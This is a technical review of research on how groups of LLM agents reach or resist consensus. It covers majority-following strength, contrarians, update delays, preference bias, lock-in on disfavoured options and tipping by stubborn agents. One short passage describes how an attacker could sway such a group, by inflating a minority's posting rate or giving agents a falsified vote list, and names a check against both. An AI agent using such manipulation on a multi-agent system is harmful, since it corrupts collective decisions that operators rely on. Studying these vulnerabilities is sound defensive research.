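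This cycle requires (2a − 1)β to be above 1, the same condition as for lasting alternation when all agents revise at once. Writing λ for (2a − 1)β, the critical delay in updates per agent is

[π − arctan√(λ² − 1)] / √(λ² − 1)

For a group made up entirely of contrarians with β = 2, this comes to 1.2 updates per agent, so in a group of 50 the list would have to be about 60 updates out of date. At that point, each cycle takes three times as long as the delay. A steeper response curve makes the group more sensitive to delay, and with β = 5, a list 18 updates old is enough. If contrarians are a minority, delay cannot destabilise an even split that would be stable without it.

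Delays that vary between agents can prevent the cycle. Touboul placed contrarians around a circle, with longer delays and fewer links between agents that were further apart. They moved in step only on a medium-sized circle. A larger circle increases the average delay, but it also makes the delays vary more, so the agents receive a less coherent signal.

In an agent system, delay can come from a stored summary of the votes or from agents that take a long time to answer. The designer can shorten the delay by refreshing the summary more often or by showing agents the latest count just before they commit to a position.

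### Reacting to a published tally

A public tally can make many agents react at once. *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming* (Borghesi and Galam, 2006) models a population whose members discuss in groups of three, adopt their group's majority opinion, and then react to a poll. Each supporter of the leading option abandons it with probability a, while supporters of the other option keep theirs.

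Suppose a = 0.2 and A starts with 51% support. Discussion raises this to 51.5%, but a fifth of A's supporters then leave, cutting its support to 41%. B now leads and loses a fifth of its own supporters after the next discussion. In the following polls, A has 50%, 59% and 51%. The numbers look almost periodic but never repeat exactly. This is mathematical chaos, because the rule involves no chance but a tiny difference in starting support grows exponentially, here doubling about every four polls.

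| Probability of leaving the leading option | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Stable majority after a large initial lead, chaos after a small one |
| 1/9 to about 0.30 | Chaos |
| Above about 0.30 | Regular alternation between two majorities |

At a = 0.05, an option that starts above about 56% grows to 94%, while in a closer contest support eventually wanders between 47.5% and 52.5%. At a = 0.4, the lead changes at every poll, with the leader at about 61% each time. The abruptness of the reaction matters, since Borghesi and Galam found no chaos when the probability of leaving an option rose in proportion to its support instead of jumping as soon as the option took the lead.

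The frequency of polls also matters. In a version with a = 0.1 and weaker conformity in discussions, two rounds of discussion between polls did not produce chaos, but more rounds could. With 17 rounds, discussion enlarged the majority so much between polls that it became permanent.

An operator would recreate these conditions by telling all agents which option is leading and instructing them to challenge it. Showing agents the size of the lead could make their reaction more gradual. Letting them respond one at a time, each to an updated count, would stop them from all leaving the leading option at once.

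### Chance reversals between majorities

Even without any of these mechanisms, chance can reverse a metastable majority, after an average wait that grows exponentially with group size. Contrarians make such reversals much easier. At β = 1.5, adding 50 agents makes the wait roughly 300 times as long for conformists, as we saw, but only about twice as long if each agent opposes the majority in 10% of its updates. A reversal that would practically never happen among 200 conformists could therefore occur in a long run with 200 of these agents.

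How long a majority has lasted doesn't predict how soon chance will end it. Touboul found similarly unpredictable switching in a simulated population of 1,000 with equal numbers of conformists and contrarians. The two types leaned towards opposite options and switched sides at random intervals, while the overall average stayed near zero.

Changing the order in which agents speak may stop a cycle caused by simultaneous revision, but it will not protect a weak majority from chance reversals. For that, the operator needs a larger group, fewer contrarians, or agents that follow the majority more strongly.

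## How strongly LLM agents follow a stated majority

Researchers have measured the majority force, β, for more than twenty LLMs. The first measurements came from the 50-agent experiment in a 2024 preprint by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Large Language Model agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. Science Advances published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The ten LLMs it tested were already old by then, dating from June 2023 (GPT-4) to June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

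### What each agent saw

Each agent saw only the other agents' random names and current choices. Because it never saw its own choice, it could not stick to it for the sake of consistency, so any stability in a group had to come from the lists of other agents' choices.

LLMs often prefer one word to another. For example, they lean strongly towards "yes" over "no". De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia therefore labelled the two options k and z, between which LLMs have only a weak preference, and swapped the labels with probability one half at each step. If 30 agents support the first option, one agent may see 30 k's and the next 30 z's, so a preference for k favours both options equally often.

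Swapping the labels cannot remove a strong preference for one of them. With "yes" and "no", a unanimous "no" did not reliably produce a "no", so the averaged response never became certain even when all the others agreed. Even a weak preference makes the measured β somewhat too low. If the true β is 3 and a preference shifts the curve by 0.2 in either direction, averaging over the two labellings gives a slope of about 2.1. The experiment also describes agents that are neutral by design, because nobody swaps the labels in an ordinary group of agents.

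### The response curve and its exception

For nine of the ten LLMs, the tanh curve from the slope test fits the answers well, and only β differs between them.

If agents opposed the majority in a fixed share a of their updates, regardless of its size, they would pick A at most 1 − a of the time, even when all the others supported it. In the experiment, the probability of picking A approached 1 as the others became unanimous, so contrarian behavior of this kind must be rare among these agents. The agents dissent more often when the vote is close. With β = 2, an agent disagrees with a 60–40 majority 31% of the time and with a unanimous group 1.8% of the time, whereas in the majority-vote model the two rates would be equal.

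The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned somewhat against small majorities. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia could find no majority force for it. It is the closest of the models to a contrarian, although it did not oppose majorities consistently. Agents that lean against small majorities push a group back towards an even split, which fits the fact that the GPT-3.5 Turbo groups failed to agree. But every run began with an even split. If GPT-3.5 Turbo follows large majorities, a group that started at 45–5 might have stayed there, like the groups in an earlier section whose agents ignore a majority until it reaches 70%.

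The curves hardly changed when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly an LLM picks its words, from 0.2 to 1.0. So most of the dissent in the LLMs they checked probably doesn't come from random sampling. It may come from the lists, since two lists with the same balance of opinion differ in their names and the order of the letters. Lowering the temperature may therefore do little to help such a group agree.

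The wording of the prompt had more effect, at least on the weaker LLMs. Some of the five versions replaced "friends" with "people" or asked the agent to join a group on a social network. With two versions, Llama 3 70B's curve was very different and tanh did not fit it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's curve deviated with one version, though less. Any β for Llama 3 70B therefore depends on the prompt used.

More capable LLMs tended to follow the majority more strongly. In groups of 50, β correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, and at 0.49 with the amount of text an LLM can process at once. Both estimates are rough because they come from only ten LLMs, and the true correlation with MMLU scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.94. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues later compared a larger and a smaller LLM in each of three families and found that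 the larger one usually had the higher β, though the difference was pronounced in only one family.

### Three regimes

The measured β puts a group into one of three regimes.

If β is below 1, the group fluctuates around an even split but can move quite far from it. With β = 0.8, a group of 50 typically splits about 33–17, with either side ahead. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never reached consensus in 20 runs each. They ended with leads below 0.5, which corresponds to a split of about 37–13 in a group of 50.

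If β is between 1 and about ½ ln N, a majority forms but some agents keep dissenting. Above that range, the group soon becomes unanimous. An earlier section showed that when β is about ½ ln N, a group near unanimity contains about one dissenter on average.

The boundary is gradual. A group exactly on it would still be unanimous about 37% of the time.

The groups running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached consensus in all 20 runs, as expected in the third regime. With β = 3.75, a group of 50 should need roughly five updates per agent to become unanimous, half the number the experiment allowed. Twenty successes in 20 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

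### Critical group sizes

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia also found that β falls as groups grow. Agents running the same LLM may therefore reach unanimity in a small group but not in a larger one, because β is lower and the boundary, ½ ln N, is higher. The critical group size is the size at which β equals ½ ln N.

The first version of the preprint put the critical size where β falls to 1. The researchers noted that this gave an upper bound. They later used the boundary for unanimity instead, which lowered the estimates.

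| LLM | Size at which β = 1 (first version) | Size at which β = ½ ln N (later version) | β at the later size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 50 | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 150 | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | above 1,000 | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | above 1,000 | not known |

The later figures match those ScienceAlert reports from the published version, which does not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo's limit is above 1,000 agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested.

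The time groups took to agree supports these limits. For Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, it rose steeply near the critical size. For GPT-4 Turbo, it grew slowly up to 1,000 agents, much as the Curie–Weiss model predicts for β = 3.75. The evidence is weakest for the largest groups, because the results come from five runs for most group sizes but only three for 500 agents and one for 1,000.

At Llama 3 70B's critical size, β in the fitted rule is still 1.7, which gives a stable majority of about 96%. The few dissenters are different agents from one moment to the next. Even if β fell below 1, the agents would keep changing sides, because they have no memory and do not know which side they are on. The fitted rule therefore does not predict the outcome AlphaGalileo describes beyond the critical size, where the group splits into two factions that each stick to their decision.

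Flint et al. use "critical size" differently, to mean the group size above which the result of agreement becomes predictable, rather than the size at which agreement breaks down. Their agents remember earlier exchanges and try to settle on a common word. The word that the agents collectively favour wins more often in larger groups, and it wins every time above the critical size.

### Do larger groups weaken the majority force?

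The fall in β as the list gets longer has no obvious explanation. An agent that responds to proportions would have the same β at any list length, because it would treat a lead of 600 to 400 like one of 60 to 40. So would an agent that notices only a few entries, because its β would depend on how many it notices, not on how many there are. For example, if it followed the majority of five randomly chosen entries, its slope would be about 1.9 in a large group of any size.

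*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the fall in β to agents misreading the list. Its author, Igor Itkin, gave the original prompt to six LLMs, four of which were not in the 2024 study. The agents recognised a strong majority, with three-quarters of the list on one side, at every list length. As lists grew, some LLMs had more trouble recognising weak majorities, which lowered their β.

| LLM | β as the list grows | Size at which β falls to 1 |
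|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | too high to measure | none |
| GLM-5.2 | too high to measure | none |
| DeepSeek | constant at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | falls slowly | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | falls | about 900 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | falls | about 1,600 |

These sizes use the older criterion, so they can't be compared with the published limits of 30 to 1,000. Under the older criterion, the first version of the 2024 preprint gave about 150 for GPT-4o, one-sixth of Itkin's figure. Itkin does not claim to match the absolute values and warns that the method overestimates β for short lists.

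Whether large groups of DeepSeek agents can reach consensus depends on whether consensus requires unanimity. With a constant β of 1.9, a majority of about 97% would persist in a group of any size (970 agents out of 1,000, for example), so the table gives no limit. But ½ ln N exceeds 1.9 in any group of more than about 45 agents, so larger groups would find it increasingly hard to become unanimous.

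To test the explanation, Itkin added the number of supporters of each option to GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o's β stopped falling and became too high to measure. This is good evidence that the difficulty is in counting the supporters from the list, since the agent still had to decide whether to follow the majority. However, the test covers only one LLM with a falling β, and the added sentence also made the majority more conspicuous.

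In a second check, Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its β did not fall as the list got longer. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* treats this as evidence for its explanation, because it shows that long prompts do not weaken every response. But the result also suggests that GPT-4o can read a long list well enough when asked to.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already found something similar when they asked LLMs for the most frequent letter in a sequence of k's and z's. The table shows how often four LLMs were right on the harder sequences, in which each letter made up 40% to 60% of the total. It also shows the slope each score implies if the errors follow a tanh curve. The slopes are new calculations from the published scores.

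| LLM | Correct, 51 letters | Correct, 501 letters | Implied slope, 51 letters | Implied slope, 501 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 75% | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 76% | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 75% | 8 | 6 |

Some of the slopes fall as the sequence gets longer, but all stay far above 1. Llama 3 70B identified the more common letter with a slope of about 8 in a sequence of 51, but in a group of about 50 it followed the majority with a β of only about 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed no majority force, counted better than GPT-4 Turbo, which followed majorities closely. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia conclude that the social nature of the task must matter, not just the ability to count.

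The comparison has two weaknesses. The sequences contained no names, which makes them easier to read than the lists, and the researchers used a later release of GPT-3.5 Turbo for counting than for the group runs. Still, both sets of results fit the explanation that the older LLMs could work out the majority when asked for it but did so less reliably when asked for their own choice, and that a ready-made tally saved them this step. In that case, β would fall more because of what the prompt leads an agent to do than because of a fixed limit on what it can perceive. An operator who wants a large group to agree could include the tally in the prompt.

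In May 2026, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues reported response curves for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500. As the groups grew, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly instead of falling, while the LLMs' own preferences for one option weakened. The researchers suggest that a longer list takes up more of the prompt and so leaves less room for an agent's own preference.

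This does not directly contradict the 2024 result, because the later experiment used newer LLMs, called the others "AI agents" instead of "friends", and offered real positions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels, instead of neutral letters. Itkin's results suggest that the age of the LLMs matters most. With the original prompt and neutral letters, β fell for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B but not for the three newer LLMs. The fall in β therefore seems specific to LLMs from 2023 and 2024. Testing these older LLMs with the 2026 prompt and positions would show how much of the difference is due to the task, but no known study has done so.

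If β does not fall, the critical size is about e^(2β) agents, which rises from about 55 for β = 2 to 400 for β = 3 and 3,000 for β = 4. So small errors in β greatly change the predicted critical size.

### Influence from one neighbour and from a group

In all these measurements, an agent sees a whole list of votes. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, instead showed an agent a single neighbour's opinion, varied it from 0 to 100, and measured how far the agent's new opinion, on the same scale, moved with it. The slope of this relation, called the coupling gain, is 0 for an agent that ignores its neighbour and 1 for an agent that adopts the neighbour's opinion completely.

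Among five frontier LLMs, the gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, so if the neighbour's opinion rises by 10 points, DeepSeek's rises by about 4 and Claude's by 1.5. Repeated measurements agreed closely, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Yang found no contrarians either, since none of the five moved away from a neighbour that strongly disagreed with it.

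The gain and β measure different things, and the gain has no threshold at 1. In the 50-agent experiment, an agent could not see its own position and its answer replaced that position, so a lead grew only if the answers exaggerated it. Yang's agents start from an opinion and move part of the way towards another. If they keep doing this from their current opinions, any gain above zero eventually makes the opinions of a connected group converge.

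The LLMs also seem to have treated the neighbour's opinion like any other evidence, so the gain does not measure a specifically social influence. When Yang replaced the opinion with an impersonal number, DeepSeek's gain was 0.50, compared with 0.47 for a neighbour in the same test, and Claude's was 0.09, compared with 0.11. In the counting results, by contrast, the social form of the question made a large difference.

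The gain also failed to predict which groups would agree. Yang ran four-round discussions in groups of six agents, which wrote out their views. The groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the two lowest gains, ended with opinions 3 to 5 points apart by Yang's measure of spread. The groups running on DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen ended 59 to 76 points apart, although DeepSeek's gain implied that it would agree most readily.

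A different measurement, how far an agent moves towards a group that disagrees with it, did predict the result. Yang measured this pull by showing an agent written statements from a group whose members all disagreed with it. The pull was 0.22 for Claude and 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but 0.01 or less for the other three. Across sixteen LLMs, a stronger pull correlated with a smaller final spread (−0.70). One exception was Mixtral 8x22B, which responded strongly to the group in the test but whose discussions stayed divided.

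Yang proves that LLMs' responses to one neighbour and to a group cannot be negatively related if each neighbour simply adds to the influence of the others, as in the classical averaging models. The observed relation across fifteen LLMs was negative, but weak enough to be due to chance. The single neighbour also gave only numbers while the group gave written arguments, so both the form of the message and the number of neighbours changed. The comparison is cleaner for DeepSeek, which was also tested with a written argument from one neighbour. It moved by 0.27 in response to that argument and hardly at all in response to a group that wrote out its views, which is hard to explain by simple addition.

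Models like the tanh curve can still work when agents exchange arguments, provided that researchers fit them to that setting. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran about 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents that sent each other short messages for eight rounds. Each agent heard from only some of the others, and the prompt labelled each of these contacts as friendly or unfriendly. They fitted a version of the Ising model in which an agent's choice depends on its own leaning and its contacts' opinions. The model used only the initial opinions to predict how groups would respond to questions it had not been fitted to, and it predicted better than standard alternatives. It also worked on new types of network.

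In the fitted model, friendly contacts attracted agents more strongly than unfriendly ones repelled them, and the groups were on the ordered side of the threshold (β above 1). But a clear initial majority weakened or was overturned in as many as 11–12% of groups for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 9B. The questions were mathematical problems or political statements, so one answer often had an advantage that neutral letters lack.

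### What the rule predicts about lock-in

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that "a single measured number is enough to predict" how a whole group will behave. This is largely right about whether a majority forms when the options are neutral, the full list is visible and the agents have no memory. The number has to come from the same LLM, with the same prompt and, for the older LLMs, the same group size. One number is not enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because its curve has a different shape.

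The rule is less reliable for predicting complete unanimity, because a fitted curve gives a poor estimate of how often agents defect from a unanimous group. To predict unanimity among 1,000 agents, an experimenter needs to know whether the defection rate is below one in 1,000. Establishing this directly with reasonable confidence requires about 3,000 answers to unanimous lists without a single defection. An LLM whose β is "too high to measure" could have a defection rate of one in 500 or one in a million, and these rates imply very different limits.

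The runs in the 2024 experiment stopped as soon as the group agreed, so how long a neutral consensus lasts has only been predicted, not measured. With β = 3.75, a unanimous group of 50 should produce its first defector after about 1,800 updates, or 36 per agent. The defector should nearly always rejoin the others at its next turn, and the majority should almost never reverse. Letting the runs continue past unanimity would test the first two predictions with little extra computation. A reversal would be too rare to observe, but an experimenter could start groups at 30–20 or 35–15 and check whether they return to the larger side as often as the curve predicts.

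## What a model's own preferences do to the prediction

Majority-vote models with contrarians treat the two options as interchangeable, but LLMs usually favor one. For example, groups of Gemma 3 27B agents move to "renewable energy" even when nearly all of them start on "fossil fuels". Such a preference can lead agents to agree without influencing one another, and it makes the contrarian threshold different for each option.

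### Adding a bias to the response curve

De Marzo and colleagues represent an agent's own preference by adding a bias, h, to the tanh curve:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

A positive h favours A and a negative h favours B. An agent with h = 0.1 responds to every list as if A's lead were 0.1 larger than it is, so it is equally likely to pick A or B when B leads 55–45. If its β is 2, it picks A 60% of the time when the others are evenly split.

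A large group of these agents settles where m = tanh[β(m + h)]. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has two stable solutions, one with 99% of the group on A and one with 97% on B. A third, unstable solution between them has 60% on B. The group moves to A if support for B starts below 60%, and to B if it starts above. A group can therefore stay on B even though every member leans towards A.

If the bias grows, the B majority shrinks and the unstable point moves towards it, until the two meet and disappear. They meet where the curve tanh[β(m + h)] only just touches the line m, so the curve must have a slope of 1 there. The slope of tanh x is 1 − tanh² x, and at a solution tanh[β(m + h)] equals m. The condition is therefore β(1 − m²) = 1, or |m| = √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can stay locked on the option its members do not prefer:

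h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. Physicists call this boundary the spinodal line. The last column of the table shows how strong a preference of that size is.

| β | Largest bias that still allows lock-in on the other option | How often an agent with this bias picks its preferred option from an evenly split list |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
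| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

At β = 3, agents that pick A nine times out of ten when shown a list split evenly between A and B can still keep each other on B. A strong preference therefore prevents a group from locking in on the other option only if its members do not follow majorities too closely. If β is below 1, the group cannot lock in against its preference, however weak that preference is.

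The line applies to large groups. In a small group just inside it, the B majority is so close to the unstable point that random fluctuations soon move the group to A.

### Nine LLMs and 100 pairs of options

De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for nine LLMs, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, using 100 pairs of options. Most pairs were political, such as globalism and nationalism, but a few were harmless, such as pizza and pasta. More than 60% of the pairs fell inside the spinodal line for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller LLMs such as Llama 3.1 8B followed majorities less strongly, so fewer of their pairs fell inside the line.

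This line separated the groups that stayed on the disfavoured option from those that left it. The test used 20 random pairs for each LLM and ten groups per pair, and every group started with 95% of its agents on the disfavoured option (|m| = 0.9).

Gemma groups choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" ended on different options depending on how many agents started on each. When 70% of agents started on "biological sex classification", some of the 25 groups moved toward it and others moved away, so the unstable point must be near 70%. Llama 3.1 8B groups moved to "gender self-identification" from every starting split, so lock-in depends on the LLM as well as the question.

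De Marzo and colleagues call this kind of lock-in "collective misalignment" and conclude that aligning individual agents does not guarantee a safe group. But they count a group as misaligned if it stays on the option it would not have reached from an even split, whether or not that option is worse. They also measure bias by showing agents lists of other agents' opinions, so it may not match what an agent would say on its own. Their experiment does show that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal which option a group will hold, because that also depends on how opinions are split at the start.

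The result also depends on how the LLMs were asked. Every LLM that can reason before answering ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so the fits describe quick answers. Rewording the prompt preserved the tanh shape but changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the line. A designer would have to measure β and h with the prompt the agents will use.

### Tipping a group with temporary stubborn agents

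A group inside the line can end up on the disfavoured option because of agents that have since been removed. In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn supporters of "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. When they later removed the supporters, the ordinary agents stayed on that option. In another experiment, they added 225 stubborn supporters of non-renewable energy, more than four for every ordinary agent, but the group returned to renewable energy after the supporters were removed.

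The number needed to tip a group follows from the same equation. Let z be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let s be +1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. The lead that an ordinary agent sees is then

M = (m + zs)/(1 + z)

and the ordinary agents settle where m = tanh[β(M + h)]. Their majority disappears when a stable solution meets the unstable one, as before, which now happens at

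z_c = β(1 − m²) − 1

where m is the ordinary agents' lead at the tipping point.

For example, with β = 2 and no bias, ten stubborn agents are enough to move a group of 50 in either direction. With a bias of 0.1 towards A, it takes 15 stubborn supporters of B to move the group from A to B, but only six supporters of A to move it back. Without those six, the group stays on B after the 15 leave.

De Marzo and colleagues measured tipping points by changing the stubborn agents in small steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. Groups switched at different points in each direction, a pattern called hysteresis. Across LLMs and pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the predicted ones, with some scatter. In some cases, fewer than one stubborn agent per ten ordinary ones was enough to tip the group.

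The sweeps probably exaggerate the hysteresis. Each step allowed only 50 updates before the measurement, an average of one per agent, and groups change slowly near a tipping point. So a group could still be on its old side when the next step began, which would make the two tipping points look further apart than they are. The experiments in which the stubborn agents left are better evidence, because only the ordinary agents kept the group in place afterwards.

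An attacker may not need to add agents. De Marzo and colleagues point out that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more often can have the same effect as a larger one. Giving agents a false list of votes could also work. Checking that each agent appears once in the list, with its real position, would block both attacks.

### Agreement without influence

If every agent prefers A strongly enough, the group will become nearly unanimous even if its members ignore each other. An observer who sees only the final vote cannot distinguish this from conformity.

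In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) separated the two by fitting the answers of individual agents. The study placed copies of one LLM on a square grid of up to 35 by 35 agents, each with four neighbours. A program picked an agent at random, told it whether its neighbours' states were "yes" or "no", and asked which state it would like to have. The study used three small LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini and Mistral 7B, and about a billion queries.

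De Nobili fitted the odds of a "yes" with the formula

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2(H + Jk)

where k is the number of neighbours on "yes" minus the number on "no", J measures the influence of one neighbour, and H measures the agent's own preference. This is the tanh curve in another form, with β = 4J and h = H/(4J).

In all three LLMs, the model's own preference was far stronger than its neighbours' influence. Llama responded most to its neighbours, with J at about 0.35 and H at about 2.8 at the lowest sampling temperature. These values correspond to β = 1.4 and a bias of h = 2, but lock-in against the preference would require h below about 0.11. According to the fit, a Llama agent would give its preferred answer about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours gave the other one. De Nobili calls the resulting agreement "consensus by shared preference".

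(De Nobili stresses that H is about eight times J for Llama. This compares the preference with a single neighbour. Four neighbours who agree have half as much weight as the preference, so influence is weak but not negligible.)

A close match between group-level data and a physical model can also suggest the wrong mechanism. In the Phi-4 mini groups, the peak in fluctuations grew with the size of the grid almost exactly as it does in the Ising model, but the agents hardly responded to their neighbours. De Nobili attributes the match to coincidence, since the Ising result depends on neighbours influencing each other.

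Much of the bias probably comes from the labels "yes" and "no". De Nobili swapped their meanings in half of the runs, which balances the average over runs but leaves each group biased. The 50-agent experiment avoided this by swapping them at each update. De Nobili also found that other prompts could dramatically change the balance between preference and influence. The results therefore show that agents can agree without influencing each other, but not how often this happens.

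De Nobili suggests that agreement counts as evidence only if influence is at least comparable to bias. This seems to overrate influence, because asking more agents adds little information whether they share a preference or copy one another. Agreement is better evidence when agents reach the same answer separately and for different reasons.

A single number for bias can also combine several causes. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) distinguishes an LLM's usual stance on a topic, its tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and its bias towards the agent that opened the conversation. In dialogues on 12 questions, opinions quickly converged on a shared position. Fine-tuning an LLM on strongly opinionated statements shifted that position towards the opinions in those statements.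 An LLM's stance on the topic remains even when swapping labels can cancel its preference for a word.

### Bias and temperature in debates

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a similar equation to debates in which all agents revise at once:

m′ = tanh[(λnm + H)/T]

Here n is the number of other agents each agent sees, λ is how strongly it conforms to each of them, H is again the agents' preference, and T is the sampling temperature. If the agents have no preference, a majority can form only when λn/T is above about 1. In a small debate, the change around this value is gradual.

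The experiments varied the bias directly with a setting that makes an LLM more or less likely to produce a given word. Agents chose between the letters O and I, or decided whether Jane or John should do a job. A small bias was enough to bring the group close to unanimity at low temperatures, but it took a larger one at high temperatures.

This fits the equation, but agents that ignore each other would fit it too. With λ = 0 and H = 0.2, the equation gives a lead of 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.96 at T = 0.1, because less randomness makes each agent choose its preferred option more consistently. Changes in opinion between rounds are better evidence that agents influence each other. At low temperatures, the bias in investment advice and in judging the quality of answers grew within a round or two of the agents seeing each other's responses. A shared preference alone would have produced the full bias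 in the first round.

The effect of temperature is less certain than the paper's results suggest. De Marzo and colleagues found that response curves hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. The two studies used different LLMs and tasks, so an operator should test temperature's effect on a given group before relying on it.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* also estimates λ for each LLM from changes between rounds. λ was largest for DeepSeek V3, positive for Llama and negative for GPT models. The paper interprets the negative values as weaker conformity, but in its equation they mean that agents lean away from the majority, which would make the GPT models mild contrarians. The estimate is indirect, so an experimenter would have to confirm it by measuring the same agents' response curves.

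Mixing LLMs reduced the bias. As the experimenters varied the bias setting, groups of three identical agents ended with average leads between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Parameters fitted to the groups of identical agents closely predicted the results for the mixed groups. But mixing cancels preferences only where they differ, and De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of LLMs tend to favor the same options. Models from the same family agree most, so adding a second model from the same developer may not help much.

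### Agents that are reluctant to switch

Unlike De Marzo and colleagues, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told each agent its own previous answer, "yes" or "no", along with the percentage of its peers that disagreed. They measured what percentage of peers had to disagree for the agent to switch half the time. In the majority-vote model, that percentage would be 50%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash typically needed more than 70%. GPT-4o-mini, tested on fewer questions, needed only 40–50%, so it sometimes switched to a minority's answer. For Gemini, the figure depended on the type of question and the agent's current answer. The table shows the results for green energy, averaged over three framings of each question and ordered from the strongest lean towards "yes" to the strongest lean towards "no".

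| Question about | Disagreement needed to leave "yes" | Disagreement needed to leave "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 84.9% | 63.1% |
| Opinions | 80.1% | 61.9% |
| Beliefs | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| Intentions | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| Attitudes | 62.9% | 92.5% |

Reluctance to switch raises the numbers in both columns above 50%, while bias makes one larger than the other. On beliefs, Gemini was reluctant but had almost no bias. On values it favoured "yes", and on attitudes it favoured "no" even more strongly. GPT-4o-mini's thresholds were much lower, but they also differed between the two answers.

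These thresholds explain a result in groups of 100 Gemini agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 20 randomly chosen agents one answer and the other 80 the opposite, and ran each of ten networks ten times. Every group became unanimous for "no" when the minority held "yes", usually within four or five rounds, but the fully connected group never reached agreement when the minority held "no".

The question was whether the agent's feeling towards green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. The paper describes it as a question about intentions in one place and about attitudes in another, and the two have different thresholds. With the financial framing, leaving "yes" takes 70% or 55% disagreement, and leaving "no" takes 85% or 95%. In the fully connected network, each member of the minority sees 80 of the other 99 agents disagree, or about 81%. Under either description, this is enough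 to move an agent from "yes" to "no" but not from "no" to "yes".

It also shows why a sparser network can help a group agree. On the other nine networks, each agent had only 19 neighbours, so some members of the "no" minority saw more disagreement than others. About a quarter of the minority would have had at most two allies among their neighbours, so they would have seen at least 89% disagreement. With a threshold of 85%, these agents switch first, which leaves the rest with fewer allies. On a regular lattice, where neighbourhoods overlap, all ten groups became unanimous for "yes", in about five rounds on average. In a network of tight clusters, none did, probably because some clusters happened to contain enough "no" agents for those agents not to switch.

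The 20 dissenters in the fully connected group follow the same rule as everyone else and would join a larger majority, though they could be mistaken for contrarians. Raising support for "yes" from 80% to nearly 100% in the lists they see would tell them apart from contrarians, who would still refuse to switch.

A threshold below 50%, as for GPT-4o-mini, could delay consensus in large groups. If agents switch whenever more than 45% of the others disagree with them, members of both camps in a 52–48 group switch when their turn comes, which pushes the group back towards an even split. Chance would soon move a group of 100 away from that split and on to unanimity, but a group of 10,000 could stay near it for a very long time. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction on LLM agents.

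### How many contrarians each option can withstand

Suppose a share a of the agents are contrarians that give the opposite of the answer they would otherwise have given. The group then settles where

m = (1 − 2a) tanh[β(m + h)]

Dividing both sides by 1 − 2a turns this into the equation without contrarians, but with a majority force of (1 − 2a)β and a bias of h/(1 − 2a). Contrarians therefore make the group less conformist and its bias relatively stronger. Both changes make it harder to sustain a majority for the option that agents do not prefer. The table shows the share of contrarians, calculated from the spinodal line, at which that majority disappears.

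| β | No bias | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 5% | no stable majority |
| 3 | 33% | 22% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 38% | 27% | 20% | 14% |

A modest bias can thus halve the contrarian threshold for the disfavoured option. The favoured option has no threshold below 50%. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the favoured option still has 68% support when a quarter of the agents are contrarians. In an unbiased group, that many contrarians would remove any majority.

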